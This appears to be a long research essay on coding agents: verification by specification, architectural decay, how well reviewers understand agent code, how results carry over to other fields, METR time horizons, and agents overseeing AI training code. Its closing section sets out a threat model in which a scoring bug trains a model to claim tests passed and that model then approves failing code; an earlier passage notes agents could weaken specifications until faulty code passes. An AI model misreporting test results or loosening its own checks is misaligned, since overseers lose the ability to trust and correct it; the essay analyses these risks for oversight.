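When a team has a complete formal specification and a valid proof that the code meets it, neither people nor reviewing agents have to read the code to check that it does. Most business software has no such specification, and tests remove only some of this work because they cover only some of the inputs.

Someone still has to judge whether a change is wanted, but they now do this by reviewing the specification, which can have bugs of its own. The shop's owner doesn't have to learn logic to do this. An agent could look for cases in which two sensible readings of the request give different results and ask the owner about them. For example, it could ask whether delivery is free for a customer with a $60 basket and a $15 coupon, which the owner can answer in seconds. Vempaty and colleagues describe an automatic check, called Post2Exe, that runs a specification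 on sample answers to see whether it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. An agent can produce plenty of candidate answers for such a check, but only the owner knows which answer about the coupon is wrong.

This works if the agent notices that the request is ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis found that models often pick one reading without saying so, and pick the same one when asked again. A person who checks only the specification may also miss behaviour that it neither requires nor forbids, such as secretly copying photographs.

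The specification, like the review rules at Claude Code, needs protection from the agents, which could otherwise weaken its requirements until faulty code met them. Before grading, Ye and colleagues inserted only the parts that an agent was allowed to write into a fresh copy of the original files. A company that stops reading code would need the same kind of barrier, and a person would have to approve any change to what the software is supposed to do.

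## Whether software design still needs a person who understands the system

A specification describes what a program should do, but usually not how to organise the code. Suppose the online shop uses its free-delivery rule in five places: the basket, the checkout, the phone app, the confirmation email and the refund form. An agent could write the $50 threshold once and have all five places look it up, or it could write the number separately in each place. Customers would see no difference, and both versions would pass the same tests. A year later the owner raises the threshold to $60, and another agent updates four of the separate copies but misses the one in the refund form.

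Architecture is harder to check than a single change because a bad decision causes trouble later and elsewhere in the program. The company may also blame the wrong change. Its engineers would probably revert the move to $60, even though that change would have worked if the first agent had written the rule in only one place. Low revert rates are therefore weak evidence that agents organise code well.

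If agents can maintain a large system well for years, people may not need to understand it. Otherwise, somebody must understand it, and people who no longer write or read the code may not be able to.

### Sound changes and repeated code

Agents' code does well when judged one change at a time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, though quality varied between products. Agents' code was also less likely to contain warning signs of security problems, such as a password written into the program.

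Both studies used data from 2025 or earlier. In the Python projects, agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, so people may have handled more of the changes that are easy to get wrong. Maintainers were also generally less willing to merge agents' work when it required broad knowledge of the code.

Agents do seem more likely than people to write code the program already contains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests to the crewAI project. They used a model to score how closely each new function resembled every existing one, and gave each pull request the score of its closest match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15. A high score doesn't prove duplication, and a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a close match.

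Huang and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments were slightly less angry on agents' pull requests than on people's, and suggested that reviewers were overlooking the repeated code. That may be true, but reviewers can also ask politely for a duplicate to be removed, and some may see little point in getting angry at a program.

Agents' review suggestions may also make code slightly longer and more complicated. In a study of 278,790 review conversations, Zhong and colleagues measured source files before and after 3,467 adopted suggestions from people and 5,518 from agents. Agents' suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code each, and people's added 0.09. The number of separate paths through the code, which goes up by one with each "if", rose by an average of 0.044 with each agent's suggestion and fell by 0.063 with each person's.

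These effects are small. An increase of 0.044 is one extra "if" for every 23 suggestions. Agents and people also suggested different kinds of changes. About 38% of all adopted suggestions from agents fixed defects, compared with 2% of those from people, and fixing a defect often means adding a check. One agent, Greptile, made code simpler on average. The measurements covered individual files, so they can't show whether the parts of a system still fit together.

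### What happens after several changes

To test whether a design holds up, researchers have to make agents build on their own earlier work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programs to build in three to eight rounds, with new requirements in each. The agent began every round in a new conversation and knew its earlier decisions only from the code. In one task, the agent first had to build a tool for searching Python files and later had to support other languages. If it had scattered rules about Python throughout the program, it then had to rewrite much of the code.

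The researchers measured "erosion", the concentration of complicated logic in a few functions. A function's weight is the number of paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, one function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 20 × 10 = 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 altogether. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

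Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs, compared with 34% in 473 open-source projects. It rose during 77% of the agents' runs and over time in 53% of the open-source projects. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. The model had written nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of one piece of code that handled them all.

The comparison between agents and people is rough, because they built different programs and the agents' standard instructions didn't ask for tidy code. People's designs also decay over time. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) cites earlier research in which structural flaws persisted, compounded and were hard to remove during ordinary development.

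Telling agents to avoid bloated code made the code tidier but, judging by test results, no easier for them to extend correctly. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the average for the open-source projects. But the number of rounds it finished with every test passing also fell, from 29 to 18 out of 196.

Newer models have improved only a little on this test. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, having passed 32 of 196 rounds. Its code is much less repetitive than GPT-5.5's but slightly more eroded. It passed the tests of the main features in 69% of rounds. To pass a round fully, a program must also pass hidden tests of unusual cases and all the tests from earlier rounds, so one early mistake can make every later round fail.

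A low score on such a test could mean that bad design made later work harder, or only that old bugs were still there. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the original developers' code and once from its own.

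Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers'. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. But nearly all of the loss came from cases where the agent's earlier code already failed some of those tests. Agents seldom repaired these failures, and they ended with every test passing in only 1.9% of such cases. When the earlier code passed those tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

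The agents never saw the tests, so they had no sign that they had inherited a failure. A team that keeps the tests from every change and runs them before each merge should catch many of these faults, but not those for which nobody wrote a test.

One case does resemble the shop's five copies. The task was to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The original developer defined the affected terms once for the whole file, while the agent edited only the lines the task used. On a later task, the agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version and failed when it started from its own.

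Such cases were the exception among programs that passed their earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also found no feature of the agents' code, such as its complexity or the number of files it affected, that predicted failure on the next task. Agents may write messier code than people, but over a few changes the mess seems to cause them far fewer problems than undetected bugs do.

It is harder to know what happens in a large system over years. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, which an agent can read in full before each change. An agent can't do that at Spotify, where agents work on 20 million lines of code and AI writes 73% of pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company's chief architect.

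*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) tested whether agents see less of a large codebase than people do. If they do, reviewers of agents' changes should have to point to code outside the change more often as the codebase grows. The evidence was weak because reviewers of people's changes in the same projects also did this more often in larger codebases, so size may make work harder for everyone.

### Choosing between designs

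Choosing a good design takes a different skill from keeping one tidy. Senior SWE-Bench, a test from the AI data company Snorkel AI, scores solutions on whether they work and on whether they also meet its design standards. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 found working solutions to more of the tasks than Claude Fable 5 did (56.8% compared with 46.5%), but found solutions that were both working and well designed for far fewer (15.9% compared with 29.1%).

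Later in July, three models tied for first place with 33 well-designed solutions each. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that all three produced a well-designed solution on only 13 tasks, while at least one did on 55. A reviewer who could always recognise the best of the three designs would therefore end up with 55 good ones instead of 33. These scores reflect how well the design meets the benchmark's criteria when the agent finishes, not how well the code copes with later changes.

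An agent can make a design decision without anyone noticing. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues in which changing only the wording of a request led agents to build differently structured systems for the same task. In the paper's own experiments, instructions to the coding agent failed to change a program's structure, but an AI reviewer that considered how well the program's parts belonged together did change it. An agent reviewer can therefore affect architecture, but whether it improves the architecture has to be judged separately.

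### Three decisions at Claude Code

Adam Wolff described three design decisions on the Claude Code team in his November 2025 talk *Engineering at AI Speed*. Claude already wrote or helped write most of the product's code, but Wolff and his colleagues chose the designs.

Wolff rebuilt the part of Claude Code that handles typing because the program has to respond to individual keystrokes. Programmers usually advise against rebuilding this part of a program, because users expect dozens of small behaviours from it. Wolff's version was a self-contained piece of about 300 lines with thorough tests. Foreign-language characters later caused bugs and typing became slow, but the team fixed both problems quickly with Claude's help. A colleague also added an alternative set of keyboard commands in a single pull request. The design suited agents because they could change one piece, run its tests and ignore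 the rest of the program.

Claude Code also runs commands on the user's computer. Wolff's first version ran one command at a time in a continuous session. It had plenty of tests, but it became a bottleneck once the team wanted Claude to run several commands at once. The team deleted it and its tests, and replaced it with a version that started a fresh session for each command. That version lost users' personal settings, and colleagues rejected it after about a day.

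Wolff took three weeks to work out how to copy the settings into each session, and users kept finding exceptions for months. Claude helped less here, and its ideas about what would work were often wrong. The old tests didn't help either, because they confirmed that the first design behaved as Wolff had intended, and the intended behavior was wrong.

Wolff's third decision was to move saved conversations from ordinary files into a SQLite database. At a financial company where he had worked, keeping records consistent was the top priority. But the database software wouldn't install on some users' machines, so they could no longer start Claude Code. Wolff had wanted SQLite mainly so that several copies of a program could use it at once, but a colleague then pointed out that it had awkward limits when used that way. He removed it after about two weeks.

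Wolff understood the product and still chose the wrong database. An agent that had studied SQLite's documentation might have warned him about the database's limits, but it might not have known that users would forgive a muddled conversation history more readily than a program that wouldn't start. Wolff himself recognised this only after releasing the feature.

According to the talk's published summary, the bottleneck has moved from writing code to making architectural decisions. Wolff puts more weight on how fast a team learns from those decisions. When people wrote all the code, they debated a design at length because a mistake could waste months. Now a team can build the design, see what users do and remove it if it fails. This weakens the argument that somebody must understand a system well enough to get its design right in advance.

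But this kind of trial works only if a bad decision causes trouble quickly and is easy to undo. The database caused trouble within a week, and the team could go back to files. A bank can't try out a new way of storing its customers' balances and drop it two weeks later. The shop's five copies of the delivery rule would pass such a trial because they do no harm for a year.

The Claude Code team has since handed more of its work to agents. According to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an agent that takes requests in Slack now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, the team's director of engineering, names verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks. The team has largely replaced design documents with prototypes and discussions in pull requests.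 But Fung still wants human experts to review security-sensitive code, and she looks for engineers with a deep knowledge of computer systems when hiring. The team delegates nearly all its coding but evidently still finds some people's understanding worth paying for, though Fung expects the balance between people and agents to change as models improve.

### How well people understand what they approve

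Many teams may already understand too little of their systems. Kerner (2026), in the technology news site VentureBeat, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written.

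Of those surveyed, 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it merged. But 58% said they understood the code's purpose without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture. Requiring a person's approval therefore does little to protect the design at most of these companies.

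The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and stands to gain if companies think their engineers are overwhelmed or that agents shouldn't check their own work. The survey also measured confidence rather than understanding. Some of those who felt confident may have been wrong, as Spinellis would expect, and some of the others may have understood more than they thought. The figures also don't show how much has changed, because Microsoft's reviewers often didn't understand their colleagues' changes in 2013 either.

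A larger survey supports this. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, and 38% said reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Only 48% said they always checked AI-generated code before committing it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites another vendor's finding that the number of pull requests merged with no review had risen by 31.3%. He finds this figure the hardest to dismiss because nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

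The person who benefits from producing code quickly is often not the one who has to understand it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Most of the conditions the practitioners set concerned the person submitting the change. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing the automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code afterward.

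When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call the extra work "reviewability debt". It can arise even when the code is correct. If a stranger sends an open-source project 2,000 correct lines with no explanation, a volunteer must work out what they are for and whether the project will have to maintain them. Rahman and colleagues cite a study which found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had a policy on AI. About three-quarters of those policies required a person to be involved.

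Companies have a similar problem with accountability. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said that if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it, the person who had requested the change was accountable. Another 14% named the person who had approved it. The requester may know exactly what they wanted without knowing anything about how the program does it.

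### Whether understanding can keep up

Spinellis argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it, because they have to judge code they did not write. But most programmers came to understand a system by writing its code. As a team relies more on agents, it therefore needs more understanding to supervise them but gains less from its daily work.

A simple model shows how quickly a team could fall behind. Suppose people understand a share *K* of a system's parts. Each month, agents change a share *c* of the parts so much that people's old understanding no longer applies, and people study a share *s* of the parts that they don't yet understand. They lose *c × K* and gain *s*, so their understanding settles at

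*K* = *s* / *c*

If 5% of a system's parts change each month and people study 4%, they end up understanding 80% of the system. If the rate of change triples to 15%, roughly matching the one-year growth in code submitted per developer at Meta, that share falls to 27% even though people study as much as before. This model understates how much understanding teams lose when they use agents, because it leaves out what programmers used to learn by making the changes themselves.

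It also shows two ways to escape the dilemma. If an agent's explanations let people learn three times as much in the same time, the team would be back at 80%. Alternatively, the shop's engineers could keep up with the code that handles payments and customers' data and let their knowledge of the help pages lapse. This second approach works only if they can tell which parts matter, and 68% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

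On the Claude Code team, people with a question about the code now ask Claude before they look for the author. This is quick, and an agent can read far more of the code than a colleague could remember, but its mistakes can be hard to spot. Wolff recalls times when he and Claude both became convinced that a huge bug was slowing the program down, but there was no such bug. He now looks for several independent signs that he is on the right track, which a person whose only knowledge of the system came from Claude would have trouble finding.

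Litt's lessons, quizzes and small working models take more effort from the person than asking a question, and his own experience gives some reason to prefer them to plain explanations. But a quiz taken right after a lesson may test only short-term recall, and an agent that has misunderstood the code will repeat its mistake in both the lesson and the quiz.

A team could run an inexpensive test of whether these tools work. One group of engineers would read an agent's explanation of a change, a second would read it and also take the quiz or use a working model, and a third would spend the same amount of time reading the code. A month later, all of them would try, without an agent's help, to find a fault in that part of the system and propose a sensible extension to it.

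## How far the result for code carries over to other work

Software work is unusually easy to automate. When an agent changes the online shop's delivery rule, a computer can run a thousand tests in minutes for almost nothing. If a fault gets through, an engineer can often restore the old version the same afternoon. Most of what the agent needs to know is written down in the code, its history, bug reports and discussions on old pull requests. Models have also learned from enormous amounts of public code. Feedback is quick, because crashes appear in the logs within minutes and customers complain within days.

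Public code and written context make an agent better at coding. Tests, reversible releases and quick feedback make its mistakes easier to find and less harmful. A company can therefore use a coding agent that gets one change in fifty wrong, though it could never accept that error rate from an agent performing surgery. Part of an agent's good record on code comes from these conditions, and that part won't carry over to work that lacks them.

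### Practising with an answer key

Work that is easy to check is also easier for a model to learn, because in reinforcement learning developers have to find out which attempts succeeded before they can reward them. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming problem and about 50 succeed. A good set of tests picks out those 50 in minutes, while a person who spent ten minutes checking each attempt would need about 167 hours.

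If there are no tests, developers can use another model as the grader. An unreliable grader does the most damage on tasks where the model being graded rarely succeeds. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and gets 50 right. A grader that accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones will pass 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so almost two-thirds of the attempts it rewards are wrong. If the model got 500 right, the same grader would pass those 500 and 50 wrong ones, and only 9% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

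Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found a recent acceleration on three measures of capability, all focused on programming and mathematics. It notes that computers can easily check answers in both fields, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up. But it found no clear acceleration on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code that a computer also scores. Models take that test without outside tools, and developers have not recently focused on training them to work that way. Epoch AI had too little data on WeirdML to be sure, but the result suggests that easy checking speeds up progress only if developers choose to train models for the work.

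### Mathematics, medicine, science and schools

The table compares routine software with four other kinds of work. The ratings are rough, and every field contains some tasks that are much easier to check than others.

| Work | Cheap, reliable test | Mistakes easy to undo | Context in writing | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine software | Usually | Usually | Mostly | Minutes to weeks |
| Mathematical proof | Yes, if a computer can read the proof | Yes | Almost all | Minutes to months |
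| Prescribing for acne | No | Mostly | Partly | Weeks |
| Laboratory science | Sometimes | Often, at a cost | Partly | Weeks to years |
| School policy | No | Slowly | Partly | Years, and people dispute it |

Mathematics is the field most like software, and in some ways it is easier to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That success rate would be unacceptable in a doctor, but in mathematics it does little harm as long as someone can tell which attempts worked.

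The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with proofs that a computer can check. Readers of those 325 or so papers don't have to follow the argument to know that it is sound. They only have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, as they would with formally verified software. For the other 400, somebody has to read the proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). A proof checker would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, but a tired reader could easily miss it. Three withdrawals in a day don't give an error rate, since experts can't have read most of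 the papers by then.

Mathematicians had also stated the open problems precisely in advance and agreed that they were worth solving, so choosing what to work on wasn't part of the model's task.

Unlike code, a prescription can't be run through a thousand tests before the patient takes it. Utah is relaxing human checks on AI prescribing in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

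These checks should reveal common mistakes, but 500 patients are too few to reveal rare ones. If prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 500. The rule limiting the AI to a short list of topical treatments probably protects patients more, because someone who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it. Utah has in effect picked a part of medicine where mistakes are nearly as easy to undo as in software, so success there would be weak evidence about whether AI can safely prescribe cancer drugs.

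A good test score can mislead in medicine. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. On old records, its test score therefore counted cases a doctor had already noticed as successful predictions. The tool was much simpler than today's agents, but the mistake was in the test, and a more capable model could score well on it for the same reason.

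Scientists can test their ideas, but often slowly. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

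Meta's engineers saw the same thing when agents began writing more code than people could review. But agents can take over much of the testing of code, while a biologist may have to wait three weeks for cells to grow, whether a person or an AI planned the experiment. The survey is also limited because Google, which sells AI, helped run it, and the scientists estimated their own savings. A longer backlog may not be bad if AI produces more good ideas and helps a laboratory pick the best ones to test.

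In school policy, where feedback is slow and disputed, officials have acted on little evidence. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, or 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

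An agent reviewing the New York policy could check the arithmetic and point out that the ban stops before high school, but it could not run the policy to see whether children learned more. A district could run a trial, but that might take a school year, and people would still disagree about the result. If students who used AI got higher marks but wrote less on their own, parents who care most about marks would call that a success and others would not, and no further data would show which group was right.

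Human officials have to make these decisions with the same poor feedback, so the lack of a test doesn't show that agents would do worse than people. But it makes it very hard to show that they would do better, and it leaves developers with little to train on. People put up with officials whose judgment they can't verify partly because they can vote them out or sack them, and they would need some other reason to trust an agent.

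### What METR measures

Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work. Ten days later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported fast gains on checkable tasks and some progress on tasks that are hard to score.

METR's main measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which works out to about tenfold a year.

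A 27-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, and an employee who already knows the project might do the same task much faster. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most office work. METR also found that agents' scores fell substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

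The 50% figure is also easy to misread as an even chance of success on every task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This partly answers Narayanan's question about whether an agent fails at particular tasks or at random, because GPT-5 did both. A company would need to identify the tasks at which an agent always succeeds before it could safely hand them over.

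ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

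Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Models therefore found it much easier to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons is well supported, but equal proportional increases in horizon don't represent equal gains in ability.

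METR also gave models work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on the design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This bar is presumably lower than the standard for a test METR would want to use.

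### Research without an answer key

The evidence for a "chasm" comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The findings were not yet public, so the agents could not look them up. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to the web and to computers for its experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

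The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use what was left.

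The most relevant result for oversight is that AI reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found in the agents' papers. The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for criticism, and over dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of redesigning the research. The ability to find faults in a paper evidently carried over from code better than knowing what to do about them.

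That is encouraging for agent review, but the experiment doesn't show that these reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because a reviewer that rejects everything will also be right about every bad one. The specific faults they found are better evidence of skill than the rejections are.

The experiment covered only two papers. The human reviewers knew that AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way. An expert might mark a machine's paper down unfairly, but the papers scored two and one, so the bias would have to be large for either to deserve acceptance. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own coding tool, produced nearly all the same failures. Both models are now several months old.

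### Whether the two findings conflict

METR and Kapoor's group agree that agents are much better at checkable work than at open-ended work. They seem to disagree about whether that gap is narrowing, but neither has measured it in a way that would settle the question.

To show that a gap is growing, you need measurements of both sides at two or more dates, on the same scale. Kirgis and colleagues measured open-ended research in mid-2026 and have not yet published a second round. METR has results a year apart on designing tests, but it reports them as positions relative to a bar and reports checkable work in hours. Nobody can say whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is more or less progress than a tenfold increase in hours.

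Both descriptions could be right. If agents improve quickly at checkable work and slowly at open-ended work, the gap grows even though they get better at both every year. For someone deciding whether to hand over a task, the size of the gap matters less than whether agents can do that task well enough. If agents went from hopeless to useful at designing tests, the work of people who design tests would change, even if agents had improved much more at coding.

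In a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) limited its claim to "verifiable tasks", on which it called the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1. It based this mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly, which can be scored by timing, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary.

Results also vary widely within software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on work that its researchers gave to agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). A computer can usually test whether such code is fast and gives the right output. If that was true of these tasks, agents can fail often even at work that is fairly easy to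 check.

Real assignments generally seem to be harder for agents than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies with estimates derived from METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on a separate index of AI capability into task lengths to get these estimates, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's. Still, conversion errors would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold difference, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

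### What companies have automated so far

Companies have handed little of their cognitive work over to AI, which may seem to conflict with a forecast that AI could do most of it. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that show a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not risen.

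These figures are weak evidence of what the technology can do. Electric motors also did little for factories at first, even though they worked well. A company may not have tried the latest models, may not trust them with customers' data, or may need a year to reorganise a department around them. Others may be waiting for a regulator or an insurer.

Profit is an even less direct measure. Suppose every accounting firm in a city cuts its costs by 10% with AI, and competition then forces them to lower their fees by the amount they saved. Their clients get the savings, and the firms' profits stay the same even though AI has taken over part of the work. A company's managers may also be unable to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that year.

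The figures don't support strong claims about capability either. The Census share counts any business that uses AI, so a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as one that lets agents run its accounts. High use in computing fits the idea that AI spreads first where work is in text and easy to check, but it could also be because people in computing hear about new tools earlier than most.

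Slow adoption would be stronger evidence against the capability claim if it lasted. If agents could reliably do most office work for much less than people cost, some company would eventually use them to undercut its rivals. One year of flat adoption in a survey is too short a time to expect this to happen. If adoption were still slow after ten years, that would be hard to explain unless agents were less capable than they seemed or laws had stopped companies from using them.

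Companies and governments can also change the features of the work, which may make a field easier to hand over even if the models don't improve. Kapoor and colleagues argue that identifying a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis. If slow clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, the next step is to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Software became easy to check because programmers spent decades writing tests and building ways to undo a release. Utah's staged pilot is a small attempt to build something similar for prescriptions.

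### How much of the third premise survives

The third premise of the argument from code to most cognitive work was that other work requires the same abilities as overseeing code. As a claim about abilities, this is largely true. Models that find faults in programs can also find them in proofs and research papers, and the AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the objections that experts did. An agent that can compare code with a specification can probably compare a contract with a list of agreed terms.

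The result for code has carried over much less well to work that requires judgment without a stated standard. The research agents couldn't tell when a question was adequately answered or when to abandon an approach, and METR's researchers found no use for the tests that models designed. Programmers need the same judgment to choose an architecture or decide whether a feature is wanted, and agents are weaker at those parts of software work too.

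The argument's conclusion also requires agents to work reliably in each new field, which their shared abilities can't guarantee. An agent as able as those on the Claude Code team would do more harm in a field without tests or a quick way to undo mistakes. To replace people there, it would have to be more reliable than it is at code, or somebody would have to build the missing checks.

This could divide a single job, such as an accountant's. An agent can match payments to invoices, and the bank statement will show whether the totals agree. But it may take two years to find out whether a customer in financial trouble will pay a disputed bill, and the company has to put a figure in this year's accounts. Success with code is a good reason to expect agents to take over the matching, but a much weaker reason to let them decide the figure for the disputed bill.

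## Agent oversight of the code that builds AI

Agents already do much of the work of writing and reviewing the code that trains AI models at the leading AI companies. Their mistakes could do more harm here than anywhere else in software, because a mistake in this code can change the model itself, and the company may then have that model write and review the code that trains its successor.

Suppose an agent rewrites the program that scores a model's answers during training, and a bug adds a small bonus to any answer that claims all the tests passed, even if they didn't. A reviewing agent approves the change. Over millions of attempts, the new model learns to claim that tests passed. The company then has it review code, and it approves changes whose tests failed. Engineers who find the bug can revert the change to the scoring program in a minute, but that doesn't undo what the model has already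 learned.

### From one model to the next

For a fault to pass down like this, six things have to happen:

1. Agents write or edit the code that trains, tests or monitors AI models.
2. A fault gets into that code, by accident or because of some bad tendency in the agent that wrote it.
3. Reviewers let the fault through.
4. The next model learns something bad because of it.
5. Tests and monitors fail to reveal what the model learned.
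6. The company has that model write and review the code for its successor.

Companies have disclosed examples of most of these separately, but no public report describes a single fault that went all the way round.

Agents write code at both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though not yet all of it, according to its *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it.

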